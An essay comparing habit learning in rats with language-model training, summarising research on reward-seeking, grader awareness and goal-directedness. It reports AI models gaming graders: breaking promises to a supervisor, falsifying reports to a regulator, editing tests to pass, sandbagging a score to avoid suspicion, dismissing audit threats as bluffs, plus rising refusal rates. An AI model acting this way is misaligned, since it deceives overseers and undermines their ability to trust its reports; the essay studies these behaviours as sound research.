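Variety in training clearly helps with skills. Zeng and colleagues trained models on up to 256 of their problem generators and tested them on 2,500 problems from 50 others. Models trained on more generators consistently did better on the unfamiliar problems. When the researchers used all 400 generators to continue training a strong model with 1.5 billion weights, its scores on six public tests rose by 3.37 points on average. Continuing the model's original training raised them by 0.49 points, using more than three times as much computing.

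Skills can also carry over only partly. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) reports that an agent trained on four kinds of simulated household task succeeded 58.1% and 36.0% of the time on two unfamiliar kinds, compared with 42.8% and 21.2% for prompting without this training. Another training method, which encourages exploration, did better than both.

A disposition, such as honesty, is a different matter, because a model may be able to give an honest answer and still not do so. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether rewarding good conduct in some situations changes conduct in others. They used a language model to write conversations that combined 15 traits, including truthfulness and fairness, with 12 domains, such as health, law and engineering. Each conversation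 had its own grading criteria. They replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning with these conversations, and compared that model with one that had the same amount of ordinary training.

The model with the new conversations scored higher on 44 of 53 other tests of safety and good conduct, by 9.1 percentage points on average across all 53. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, as were three declines. Some of the gain came with more refusals, which rose from 13.2% to 23.9% of answers on the safety tests and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations. When the team compared only questions that both models had answered, the new model still did better on 19 of 20 tests.

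Variety of domains does not seem to explain the spread. In another run, 5% of the training consisted only of conversations about health, and the model improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. On a set of impossible programming tasks that test whether models cheat, its score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. The other 95% of the training was still varied, so the result does not show that narrow training alone would be enough.

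The reward mattered more than the conversations. When the team kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions, the model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, whereas with the original rewards it had improved significantly on seven. This is consistent with the coin example. The conversations put values in conflict. In one, a user has 50 minutes to brighten the lights on hundreds of busy robots before an important visit, and changing the setting means a risky software update. Pleasing the user and avoiding risk often go together, but here they conflicted. Of all the training described so far, this comes closest to a choice between outcomes, although the grading criteria still determined in advance which outcome should take priority.

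Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, attributes some failures of safety training to the same ambiguity, since examples of good behaviour can fit several principles. It proposes first training a model on documents that explain the intended principles. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found in *Teaching Claude Why* that explaining the reasons for good behaviour improved results in unfamiliar situations more than demonstrations alone did, according to Jagadeesh and colleagues.

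Training a disposition this firmly could also make it rigid. Jagadeesh and colleagues tested for this by adding instructions to the prompt that told the model to act as a bad medical adviser. On five health tests, the ordinary model's average score fell from 0.395 to 0.144, and the specially trained model's fell from 0.455 to 0.336. Instructions to be a careful adviser raised both models' scores by about 0.09. The specially trained model's resistance was therefore selective, since a model that had become less responsive to instructions in general would also have gained less from the good ones.

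## Which learning rules would produce habits, and do AI models use them?

The same training condition can affect rats and AI models differently if they learn by different rules, so matching conditions is not enough to compare them. Theorists have proposed several rules to explain why rats sometimes keep working for a spoiled food. The rules imply different definitions of a habit, and some are closer than others to how developers train language models.

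### Stored values and planned values

Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, proposed that the brain estimates the value of an action in two ways. The first, called model-free learning, stores one number for each action and corrects it with experience. In its simplest form:

Q ← Q + η · (r − Q)

Here Q is the stored value, r is the reward just received, and η, between 0 and 1, sets the speed of learning. The difference r − Q is the reward prediction error. A rat that has learned Q = 1 for pressing a lever has no record of which food produced that value. Illness makes the food disgusting but does not change Q, so the rat keeps pressing until it presses and gets the bad food.

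In the second way, model-based learning, the animal learns what each action leads to. When choosing, it works out an action's value by following the chain of consequences, so spoiling the food immediately lowers the value of pressing.

Stored values and planning both estimate an action's value with some error. Stored values improve slowly because each update carries information about a reward back by only one action. Planning uses every observation at once, but Daw and colleagues assumed that each extra step of planning adds noise. Their model uses the less uncertain estimate as the action's value.

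In one simulation, a rat had to press a lever and then enter the food tray. Planning controlled both actions at first. After long practice, stored values controlled the lever press, which is two steps from the food, while planning still controlled entering the tray. When the simulated rat had two actions that earned two different foods, it had less experience with each, so the stored values stayed uncertain and planning continued to control both actions.

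Daw and colleagues also use the model to give a new explanation of why thirsty rats cut back on the first of two actions only after tasting the spoiled sugar again. They suggest that tasting a food makes the planning system's estimate of the food's value more certain, which helps that system take control of actions further from the food. They predict that rats with damage to the stored-value system would not need the extra taste.

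Daw and colleagues did not simulate interval schedules. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, by Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray, identifies another weakness in the 2005 model. Its planning system keeps working after it no longer controls behavior, so the model wrongly predicts that practice does not make decisions faster. The model also uses fixed noise in planning as a substitute for limits of time and memory, which it does not represent.

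### Planning only when it is worth the time

Keramati and colleagues proposed a rule under which an animal plans only when the gain from planning outweighs the reward lost in the meantime. Long practice also produces habits under this rule. In their simulation with one lever, a simulated rat that had earned 40 rewards became no more likely to press the lever than to take the other available action as soon as the food was spoiled, while one that had earned 240 hardly changed its behavior at first.

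The simulated overtrained rat did adjust later in the test. With no food arriving, its average rate of reward fell towards zero, so it gave up almost no reward by planning and began to plan again. Balleine and Dezfouli cite an experiment in which real overtrained rats also became more sensitive to devaluation as the extinction test went on, though they explain the change differently.

The rule doesn't distinguish between ratio and interval schedules as such, but it predicts that habits should form sooner on richer schedules. If planning takes two seconds, a rat pressing 20 times a minute loses about 0.03 pellets by planning on a 60-second interval schedule and 0.12 on a 15-second one. Hu and colleagues found habits only in rats that had earned many rewards at a high rate, which fits this prediction. However, Garr and colleagues found that after moderate training, rats adjusted on the rich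 schedule and not on the lean one.

The rule also predicts that free choice keeps behavior goal-directed only when the options are about equally good. If one option is clearly better, the rule predicts habit, whereas Daw and colleagues' model predicts goal-directed control in both cases. Keramati and colleagues knew of no experiment that had tested these conflicting predictions.

Holland's rats became habitual although both their actions earned the same food. This result is weaker evidence against the rule than it first seems because, as Keramati and colleagues point out, the rats learned the two actions in separate sessions and so never had to choose between them.

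The rule's most doubtful assumption is that planning always gives the right answer. Rats that ignored devaluation after only two training sessions probably had not yet learned what pressing produced. With perfect knowledge of outcomes, they would have pressed less.

### Strengthening whatever is repeated

Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig argued in 2019 that habits involve no values at all. In their model, doing something in a situation strengthens the tendency to do it there again, whatever the result:

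H ← H + α · (1 − H) after the action
H ← H + α · (0 − H) after any other action

H is the strength of the habit and α is the speed of learning. A separate goal-directed system also influences behaviour, but less so when reward depends only weakly on the action, as on an interval schedule.

This rule and a reward-prediction-error rule give different results for the same history. Suppose both start at zero with a learning rate of 0.2. A rat presses a lever ten times and gets a pellet each time. The experimenter then makes the rat averse to the pellets, without letting it press. Next, the rat presses the lever ten times without reward. Finally, it presses a different lever five times, also without reward.

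| What has happened so far | Stored value of first lever (Q) | Habit strength of first lever (H) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten rewarded presses | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Pellets spoiled, no presses | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Ten unrewarded presses | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| Five presses on the other lever | 0.10 | 0.32 |

The two rules give the same result in the first two rows, so insensitivity to devaluation early in an extinction test cannot distinguish them. If the action continues without reward, the stored value collapses, but the habit keeps growing until the rat does something else.

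*A habit and working memory model as an alternative account* (Collins, 2025) found evidence for a repetition rule in seven datasets, in which 594 people learned by trial and error which of three responses went with each of several pictures. With two or three pictures, people avoided their earlier mistakes. With six, people in most of the datasets no longer avoided them, and in two datasets their late mistakes tended to be ones they had already made. The best model combined a fast, limited working memory with a slow process that updated in the same way after mistakes and successes.

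Collins also simulated the slow process alone, and it performed at chance. When paired with a memory that steered it towards good choices, it repeated those choices and came to look like ordinary reward learning. The main weakness of repetition rules is therefore that something else has to pick the right action first. Collins did not devalue any outcome, so the idea that the slow process produces habits in rats is an inference.

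*Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues, 2025) reports a brain signal in mice that such a rule could use. The researchers trained mice to go left or right depending on whether a sound was mostly low-pitched or mostly high-pitched. They recorded dopamine, a chemical messenger, in a brain region called the tail of the striatum. The dopamine response to a movement shrank as the mice learned which movement went with each sound, and grew again when an unfamiliar noise replaced a familiar sound. Rewards that were larger or smaller than expected did not detectably change the response.

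Greenstreet and colleagues call this signal an action prediction error, the difference between the action taken and how strongly the animal's situation predicted it. Artificially boosting the signal made mice more likely to repeat the action they had just paired with the sound. *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* reports that people's habits for sequences of actions also grew with the number of repetitions alone.

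### Actions joined into sequences

Balleine and Dezfouli proposed that habits are sequences of actions that run without separate evaluation of each step. They tested this with a game in which players made two choices. The first usually led to one of two slot machines and occasionally to the other, and then players chose which arm of the machine to pull. After a win, players who repeated their first choice tended to pull the same arm again, even when they had arrived at the other machine. They did so in under 379 milliseconds, compared with more than 437 when they pulled the other arm, which suggests that they had chosen both actions at the start.

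A team led by Sean Ostlund distinguished presses that rats followed with a visit to the food tray from presses that they did not. Devaluation reduced pressing in general, but it reduced press-and-visit sequences less, as the account predicts.

The account has trouble explaining habits in the standard experiment. The spoiled pellet is the result of the whole sequence, so rats should evaluate it and stop. Balleine and Dezfouli answer that a habit persists when the pellet falls inside a longer sequence that also includes, for instance, leaving the tray and turning back to the lever. Researchers can't see where a rat's sequence begins and ends, so this answer can fit the result whether the rat stops or persists. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* describes two experiments in which people used both chained sequences and stored values, so sequences may not be the only source of habit.

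### Planning for the wrong situation

An animal could also look habitual while planning every action. Garrett, Allan and Daw (2023), in *Model based control can give rise to devaluation insensitive choice*, simulated an agent that stores no values. It plans from what it knows about the consequences of its actions, but it also has to infer which of several situations it is in, and what it learns in one situation does not carry over to another.

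The agent earned pellets by pressing a lever in 30 or 60 training trials, then became ill after eating pellets. After 30 trials, it usually treated the illness as new information about the same situation and pressed less. After 60, the illness was more surprising, so the agent more often inferred that it was in a new situation. When it returned to the lever, it still valued pellets as before and pressed about as much as agents that had never associated pellets with illness.

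The simulated agent nevertheless refused pellets offered without a lever, because that test resembled the illness trials more than the pressing trials. Bouton's laboratory had found the same pattern in rats that became ill in a different box from the one with the lever. They refused the pellets in the lever box but kept pressing for them. An animal can therefore refuse the food, which is the usual check that devaluation worked, and still not use that knowledge when it decides whether to press.

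Garrett and colleagues acknowledge that their account works less well when experimenters devalue food by feeding the animal until it is full, because the animal should notice from being full that something has changed. The account also does not easily explain why an animal would keep pressing after pressing stops affecting the food. The researchers think real habits probably have several causes.

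| Account | Long practice | Interval schedule | One action at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less uncertain system controls | Habit, mainly for actions far from the food | Not simulated | Habit sooner, because experience is concentrated |
| Planning when worth the time | Habit | Habit sooner only if food is more frequent | Habit, because the alternative is poor |
| Repetition | Habit | Habit sooner, because goal-directed control is weaker | Habit sooner, because practice is not divided |
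| Joined sequences | Habit | No clear prediction | No clear prediction |
| Planning for the wrong situation | Looks like habit | No clear prediction | No clear prediction |

All five accounts predict that long practice promotes insensitivity, but this is the least reliable of the three effects in people. Rats have still adjusted their behavior after 60 daily sessions, and after 100 sessions of working for alcohol, which is a problem for any version in which enough practice alone produces insensitivity. The repetition account covers all three conditions, though its explanation of interval schedules depends on the separate goal-directed system, much as Dickinson's rate-correlation theory does.

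### Is goal-directed control the same as model-based learning?

Many researchers treat habits as model-free learning and goal-directed actions as model-based learning. *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* notes that in both habit and model-free learning, past rewards guide behaviour in place of current goals. *Model-based learning protects against forming habits* supports the link with two experiments, in which people who relied more on model-based learning in a two-step choice task adjusted their behaviour more when the researchers later devalued a reward.

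Critics reply that model-free learning is sensitive to reward, while habits are not. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* argues that model-free learning is "entirely driven by the incentive value of outcomes", and so cannot describe behaviour that is independent of outcomes. In the lever example, ten unrewarded presses destroyed the stored value but strengthened the habit. Balleine and Dezfouli also doubt that two-step tasks measure what they seem to. In one such task, rats at first behaved as if there were only one step, so a choice that looked model-free may have come from planning based on a mistaken understanding of the task.

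The two categories do not cover every possible learner, either. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, review a method called the successor representation, which stores predictions of where behaviour will lead and keeps them separate from the value of each place:

value of an action = Σ (predicted future visits to a state × reward in that state)

Suppose a learner stores the chance that pressing a lever leads to a pellet, 90%, separately from the pellet's worth, 1, so pressing is worth 0.9. If illness reduces the pellet's worth to 0, pressing is immediately worth 0. But if the experimenter disconnects the lever, the learner corrects its 90% prediction only slowly, through new experience. This learner would pass the devaluation test without planning step by step, so a single test cannot show which kind of learning is responsible.

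Training an AI model with a model-free method does not necessarily make the model habitual. Carvalho and colleagues define a model-free method as one that finds a good policy by interacting with the environment, without using an internal model of it. GRPO fits this definition, but the network it trains may still predict the results of its actions.

### A simulated robot in a maze

In *Synergizing habits and goals with variational Bayes*, Han, Doya and colleagues (2024) gave a simulated robot extended training and then a devaluation test. The robot saw a T-shaped maze through a camera and had to find an exit. The left exit earned 1,000 points and the right 500.

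The network produced two versions of what the agent intended to do. The habitual version depended only on what the agent saw and remembered, and the goal-directed version also depended on a picture of the desired exit, which the agent used to search for a suitable action. Training pushed the two versions to resemble each other. The agent then acted on an average of them, with the more certain version counting for more:

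intention = (h/σₕ² + g/σ_g²) / (1/σₕ² + 1/σ_g²)

Here h and g are the habitual and goal-directed versions, and σₕ and σ_g are their standard deviations, which measure uncertainty. If σₕ is 0.1 and σ_g is 0.2, the habitual version gets 80% of the weight.

Han and colleagues trained 50 copies of the agent for each of four durations, from 40,000 to 320,000 movements. They then removed the reward from the left exit and gave the agent a picture of the right one as its new goal. In the next two trials, agents trained for 40,000 or 80,000 movements clearly switched towards the right exit, while those trained for 160,000 or 320,000 switched less. Practice had made the habitual version more certain, so that version had more influence on where the agents went.

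Longer training also slowed relearning, but not entirely because of habit. While relearning, agents with more training became less certain of their habits and relied more on the goal-directed version, which was slow to adapt.

The agents always had two exits to choose from, and free choice has kept rats goal-directed. But the left exit was worth twice as much as the right, a case in which Keramati and colleagues predict habit. The experiment by Han and colleagues shows that a network can become insensitive to devaluation through practice when it has a separate habitual route that gains weight as it becomes more certain. They built in both the route and the weighting, so the result does not show that networks without them would do the same.

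Several other models treat a habit as a copy of slower decisions that takes less computation. In *Dopamine role in learning and action inference*, the habit system learns to imitate the goal-directed one. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* also favors simpler copies, and trains the copy on the probabilities of all the actions the agent might have taken, not only on the one it took. *Habitizing Diffusion Planning for Efficient and Effective Decision Making* (2025) uses Han and colleagues' method to turn slow planning programs for control tasks into fast policies.

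### Repetition in the training of language models

The supervised training of language models contains something very close to the repetition rule. The network gives every possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. When training makes the token in the example more likely, it pushes the scores by these amounts:

change in score of the example's token = η · (1 − p)
change in score of any other token = η · (0 − p)

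Here p is the probability that the model had given the token. The term in brackets is an action prediction error, which is the token that occurred minus how strongly the model predicted it. No term represents whether the text led to a good result. Like habit strength, the probability settles near the token's frequency in the examples. If 70% of the examples in some situation begin by running the tests, the model will tend to do so about 70% of the time.

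GRPO multiplies the same bracket by the advantage, so repetition without an advantage has no effect. If the twenty presses on the first lever formed one GRPO group, with ten rewarded and ten not, the updates would cancel and the tendency to press would not change. Over the same presses, the repetition rule would strengthen pressing throughout, and the reward-prediction-error rule would first raise and then lower the value of pressing. GRPO also leaves the tendency unchanged at mastery, when every advantage is zero.

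When developers train a model only on successful attempts, reward determines which attempts the model trains on, but not how strongly each one counts. If a developer collects successful reports in a certain format and users later stop wanting that format, training on the old reports will still strengthen the model's tendency to use it. This resembles a habit in Miller and colleagues' sense, because the training signal does not depend on the current value of the result. But the examples also contain users' requests, and a model that learns to follow varied requests may adjust when a user asks for a different format.

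The sequence account fits language models less well, because a model sees a command's result and can then change course. But it writes the command token by token without seeing its effect, so it may complete a familiar command much like a practised sequence. A model that issues many commands before reading any results would be closer to Balleine and Dezfouli's rats.

### Short answers and written reasoning

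Written reasoning resembles planning in that it takes time and can let a model work out what an action would lead to before acting. Penalties for length make this deliberation less rewarding. NVIDIA's penalty took at most 0.05 from its video specialist's reward. If long reasoning always succeeds but earns only 0.95 after that penalty, a short answer earns more on average once it is right more than 95% of the time. Training would therefore favour dropping the reasoning on tasks the model nearly always gets right without it and keeping it on harder ones, much as in Keramati and colleagues' simulations.

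The simulated animal judges at each decision whether planning is worthwhile, so it resumes planning when reward becomes scarce. A language model with fixed weights, by contrast, has learned from past tasks when to answer briefly. If a familiar-looking task comes with a changed scoring rule, the model may give its usual short answer without working out what the change means. If so, a model should be more likely to keep its old behaviour when it answers immediately than when it reasons first, just as people pressed the old key when they had less than 600 milliseconds to prepare.

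However, written reasoning is an imperfect sign of goal-directed control. A model can reproduce a familiar line of reasoning as routinely as a familiar answer, and it may take the new rule into account without writing anything about it.

Nothing in GRPO or supervised training makes a model compare the uncertainty of two controllers, although a large network could learn to do something similar. Garrett and colleagues' explanation needs only a single learner that judges which situation it is in, and language models constantly make such judgments from their text. A model could read that the scoring has changed, repeat the new rule correctly when asked, and still judge that the old rule applies to a familiar task. Asking a model to state the new rule is therefore a necessary check but not a sufficient one, as with offering a rat the spoiled pellets. An experimenter could also vary how closely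 the announcement resembles the original training tasks. If the model adjusts when the new rule appears in the usual place and wording but not when it appears elsewhere, the failure probably came from misjudging the situation.

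## Does a model act differently once it believes the reward has changed?

An experimenter can announce a new scoring rule in a model's prompt, but the model may disbelieve the announcement or think it is a test. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) instead trained models on thousands of invented documents about what graders reward. The team, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, then gave the models programming tasks whose prompts did not mention the new rule.

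The study measures reward-seeking, the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. A model that scores well without representing a grader does not count as reward-seeking, in line with Turner's distinction between being shaped by reward and pursuing it. Reward-seeking is hard to see in ordinary use because a model that follows the grader behaves just like one that follows the developer, as long as the grader rewards what the developer intends.

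### A grader and a rival with opposite preferences

The team chose three matters of style in Python, a programming language: whether to build a list in one line (a comprehension) or in a longer loop, whether to put text in single or double quotation marks, and whether to recover from a problem or stop with an error. These choices don't determine whether a program is correct, so a model has little reason to change its style unless somebody prefers a different one.

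A language model wrote the documents, which included training video scripts, company style guides and transcripts of staff meetings. In one script, an engineer reviewing a colleague's program explains that solutions with comprehensions pass 96% of the grader's quality checks. Each belief had about 4,600 documents, or 10 million tokens. The documents described what graders reward but never how AI models behave, so a model could not simply copy the behaviour from them.

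In early trials, each model learned only one authority's preference, and the results were ambiguous. The team had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, and it learned from its documents that European law required comprehensions. It reasoned that the leadership would want to obey the law, so it wrote comprehensions. Similarly, a model that learns what the grader rewards could infer that users want the same thing.

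The final method therefore always sets the grader against a rival with the opposite preference. The team trains two copies of a model on opposite sets of documents and compares them:

grader gap = R(grader prefers f, rival prefers the alternative) − R(grader prefers the alternative, rival prefers f)

Here f is a feature such as comprehensions, and R is the share of programs that contain it. If 70% of one copy's programs contain comprehensions and 30% of the other's do, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. The rivals were users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European regulation. The regulation served as a control because it should matter little to a model writing code.

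Before most comparisons, the team converted each share R to log-odds, ln(R / (1 − R)), because a share close to 0% or 100% has little room to move. A rise from 50% to 59% adds 0.36 to the log-odds, while a rise from 90% to 99% adds 2.4.

### The gap grew during training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints from a training run of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. The run used reinforcement learning to improve the model's abilities, and the checkpoints had received no safety training. The team trained 36 separate copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three features, six pairs of authorities and two directions. They tested every copy on 14 sets of programming tasks. In ten of those sets the model also faced a moral conflict, such as whether to disable a monitor, but the team scored only the style of its code.

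Averaged over all 14 sets, the gap in the grader's favour over each of the three rivals grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints. Under the team's statistical model, the probability of a rise was more than 99.9% in each case. Gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little. Training therefore did more than make the model more responsive to anything it read about an authority's preferences.

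The rise was clear on short programming problems, but the evidence for it was weak on a set of standard programming exercises. On tasks that combined programming with an ethical dilemma, the gap between grader and user had probably shrunk. The team does not know why the results differed across tasks.

### Honesty that depends on the grader

Quotation marks are trivial, so the team repeated the experiment with honesty. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and leaders who insist on honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. In the test, the model needed a tool to finish a programming task, but could get the necessary permission only by promising a supervisor never to use that tool. The table shows how often the model made the promise and then broke it. The log-odds gaps are calculated from the two percentages in each row.

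| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

Before it read any of the documents, the late checkpoint broke its promise about as often as the copy in the 87% column. So believing that the grader rewards finishing barely changed its behaviour, while believing that the grader rewards honesty nearly eliminated the lie. Both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking in copies of the early checkpoint, probably because they drew attention to honesty in general.

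The documents described situations much like the test, so imitation could explain some of the effect. But the early checkpoint trained on the same documents and changed far less than the late one. Beliefs about the grader also affected the late checkpoint much more than the early one in a second test, where the model could avoid bad consequences only by falsifying reports to a regulator.

### Models with known preferences

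A grader gap is informative only if it is larger in models that follow their graders. Højmark and colleagues tested this by training three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to please graders, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short programming problems, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. In the other tests, it often failed for the version trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader. The team attributes this to that version's training, since the original model already leaned towards the grader.

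A stronger check used two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had separately trained with reinforcement learning. Redwood had rewarded them for passing tests on programming tasks, and they had learned to cheat by editing the tests. The average grader gap for comprehensions was 86 points in the trained version of gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 in the original, and 15 points in the trained version of the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, compared with 2 in the original. Redwood had also had the impression that the Kimi model took to cheating less strongly. The invented documents did not mention editing tests, so the training had made these models more responsive to graders in general.

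### Which animal test does this resemble?

The invented documents change which behaviour earns a high score but not how much a high score is worth. The experiment is therefore closer to a contingency test than to outcome devaluation, which makes a food less wanted while the lever still works as before. In the usual contingency test, free food reduces ΔP, the difference an action makes to the probability of reward, to zero. Here ΔP for comprehensions is positive in one copy's beliefs and negative in the other's. The nearest animal version is the harsher one in which pressing the lever stops the food from coming.

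However, it shares one important feature with devaluation. The model learns the new rule by reading, without performing the action and being rewarded for it, and receives no reward during the test. To adjust, it has to apply what it has read about the grader to the task in front of it, as a rat has to connect the lever with the spoiled pellets.

The experiments on style also lack the well-practised, previously rewarded action that every habit experiment has. Nobody has shown that o3's training rewarded one kind of quotation mark over another. The honesty test comes closer to a habit experiment, because training presumably rewarded finishing tasks, and the late checkpoint usually broke its promise to finish the task. It almost completely stopped doing this when it believed the grader wanted something else.

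A small gap, though, does not reveal a habit. Suppose that believing the grader prefers a feature raises its log-odds by g, and believing the rival prefers it raises them by d. If the two effects simply add up, and b is the starting level, the first copy ends at b + g − d and the second at b − g + d. The gap is then

2(g − d)

The gap is zero in a model that ignores both beliefs, but also in one that gives them equal weight. The early checkpoint may have given leadership's wishes nearly as much weight as the grader's, so its small gap does not show that it was acting from habit.

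*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) proposes two ways to devalue an outcome for a trained model. An experimenter could set the outcome's reward to zero in a separate phase without announcing the change, or could tell the model that the outcome is now worthless. The unannounced change would have no effect under GRPO, which makes no update when all attempts earn zero. A method with a critic would push the model away from the action when the expected reward didn't arrive, but the model would be learning by performing the action, which devaluation experiments are designed to prevent. Telling the model that the outcome is worthless is closer to what happens to the rats, as long as the model believes it.

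Devaluing approval could also help explain why a model seeks it. Højmark and colleagues distinguish a model that wants a grader's approval for its own sake from one that wants it as a means, for example to avoid being retrained, but their measure does not separate the two. If a model that wanted approval only as a means came to believe that scores no longer had any consequences, it should stop trying to please the grader. A model that wanted approval for its own sake might continue, and so might one that pleased graders out of habit, so further tests would be needed to tell those two apart.

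### Why the model became more sensitive and the rats less

Adams's rats stopped adjusting to the value of their pellets after long practice, whereas o3 became more responsive to its beliefs about reward as training went on. This may be because they were practising different things. A rat presses one lever in one box, and once the press always works, thinking about the pellet adds nothing. o3 trained on many tasks, and GRPO-like training strengthens guesses about what a grader checks when those guesses help an attempt pass. The model would then be practising the use of its beliefs about reward, so its behaviour would depend on them more as training continued.

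OpenAI has not published how often o3 repeated each task, so o3 may have had little practice on tasks it had already mastered. Some rats, including those Garr and colleagues trained on ratio schedules, also became more goal-directed with training. The o3 result is good evidence that long reinforcement learning need not make a model insensitive to changes in reward, but it does not rule out habits in particular actions, which a test of quotation marks would not detect.

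### Do later checkpoints just know more about graders?

A later checkpoint could also show a larger gap because it recalls the documents better or reasons about them more. The team found some support for this. Among the attempts with the longest reasoning in the ten sets of tasks with moral conflicts, the late checkpoint mentioned what it had learned from the documents in about 11%, and the early one in about 1%. Later checkpoints also mixed up the authorities less often.

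But direct questions showed that all four checkpoints had learned what the grader preferred. Longer reasoning did not explain the difference either, since the late checkpoint still had the larger gap among attempts of similar length. When the team repeated the analysis using only attempts in which the model correctly recalled a preference, the gap still rose, with a probability of at least 99.7% against each rival. This check is weaker than that figure suggests, because it kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's attempts in each of the ten added sets.

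Another possibility is that learning to program well makes a model think of a grader more readily than of a user. The team suggests testing this by comparing the grader with something else from programming, such as Python's official style guide, but has not done so.

A model might recognise the documents as fake and hide its real preferences. The team scanned about 80,000 attempts for signs of suspicion and found one in which a model considered that the information might be a trick. This is reassuring about the models tested, but scanning written reasoning misses any doubts a model does not write down.

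All four checkpoints come from a single training run of one model, so the result does not show how common the trend is. The experiments with Redwood's models support the idea that reinforcement learning can cause reward-seeking, but those models had learned from tests that rewarded cheating.

### What happens when the prompt states the preference

Højmark and colleagues also tried putting the preferences directly in the prompt, which takes much less compute than training dozens of copies. Both o3 checkpoints leaned towards the grader's stated preference, but the late one did not lean more strongly overall. When the preferences appeared in the parts of the prompt reserved for OpenAI or the developer, the early checkpoint leaned more strongly than the late one.

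The team trusts the documents over the prompts, partly because later checkpoints reason more about being tested, which can distort their answers. GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, favoured the grader over two rivals by 19 and 40 points when the preferences were in the user's message. When the team added a short label that made the prompt look like a test, the model went against the grader by 9 and 5 points. The late o3 checkpoint was also worse at following ordinary instructions, which would shrink its response to any stated preference. But the team expected reward-seeking to increase during training, and it counts the lack of an increase in the prompt results against that method. The case for the documents would be stronger if a third method, chosen without that expectation, gave the same ranking.

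Unless the team asked the models to think about the stated preferences, the models often wrote the program without considering them. An experimenter who announced a new scoring rule and saw no change in behavior could easily mistake this for a habit when the model had only ignored a sentence that seemed irrelevant to its task.

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a post about the same training run, describes a simpler conflict. The model outputs a number, and a hint in the prompt indicates that an odd number earns a reward, even though choosing one would go against the user's instructions. The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than the early one or the released version of o3, so training after the late checkpoint apparently reduced the behaviour.

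One variation comes close to devaluation. When the hint was in a field called "cost" or "loss" instead of "reward", the model did not follow it. The same output produced the same number, but the number was now something to avoid. The model was responding to the outcome's value, though the prompt stated that value each time, so the model did not have to rely on earlier learning about the outcome. The late checkpoint even decoded a hint written in a deliberately obscure programming language, which took long reasoning and looks nothing like an automatic response.

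In other variations the behaviour looked more rigid. The late checkpoint sometimes kept following the hint even when the prompt stated that an audit was almost certain, or that a person would read its reasoning. In several of these cases it had concluded that the threat was a bluff. Like the volunteers who did not understand that one of their rewards now cost them money, the model had not accepted that the consequences had changed, though someone who saw only its answers might call this a habit.

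### Signs of grader awareness in other models

Anthropic's system cards, its published reports on model testing, contain related evidence. Højmark and colleagues cite the card for Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training attempts, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. The card for Claude Fable 5 reports that the model internally distinguishes tasks with easily exploited graders from other tasks, and that this distinction grew during training. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its reward fell. Anthropic describes the changes in behaviour as mostly superficial, affecting style and presentation.

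A model can notice that it is being graded without acting differently, so awareness of grading is weaker evidence than a grader gap. Still, the growth of this awareness during training agrees with the o3 result, and it was found in another company's models using a different method.

An earlier card describes a version of Claude Mythos that obtained the correct answers to a task without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model chose its answer based on the consequences it expected, which is the mark of goal-directed action. A single case does not show how often models behave this way.

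### Using one's abilities for a goal

A model may respond to what the grader wants and still put little effort into the task. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use its resources and abilities to achieve a given goal. This differs from the habit researchers' definition, because it concerns how much of its ability a model uses and does not require the goal to change. They measure it with

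GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of abilities − random performance)

In one task, a model had to choose two blocks from a set of up to five and build the tallest possible tower. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but each measurement had an error of about 10%. The team separately tested how accurately the model could measure a single block, then simulated how tall its towers would be if it measured that accurately in the full task. Suppose that random towers average 15 cm, that full use of the model's measuring ability would give 17 cm, and that its actual towers average 16 cm. Its score would be (16 − 15) / (17 − 15), or 0.5.

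Most of the eight models, all available by spring 2025, scored below 1 on at least some tasks. All eight took fewer measurements when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and started building without doing so. According to the team's checks, the longer text did not cause the drop in measurements.

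This neglect could have several causes besides habit. Developers often train models to be brief, so a model may be trading accuracy for speed. Everitt and colleagues also point out that counting a model's measurements cannot separate deliberate effort from habitual repetition, since weaker models sometimes get stuck repeating the same command.

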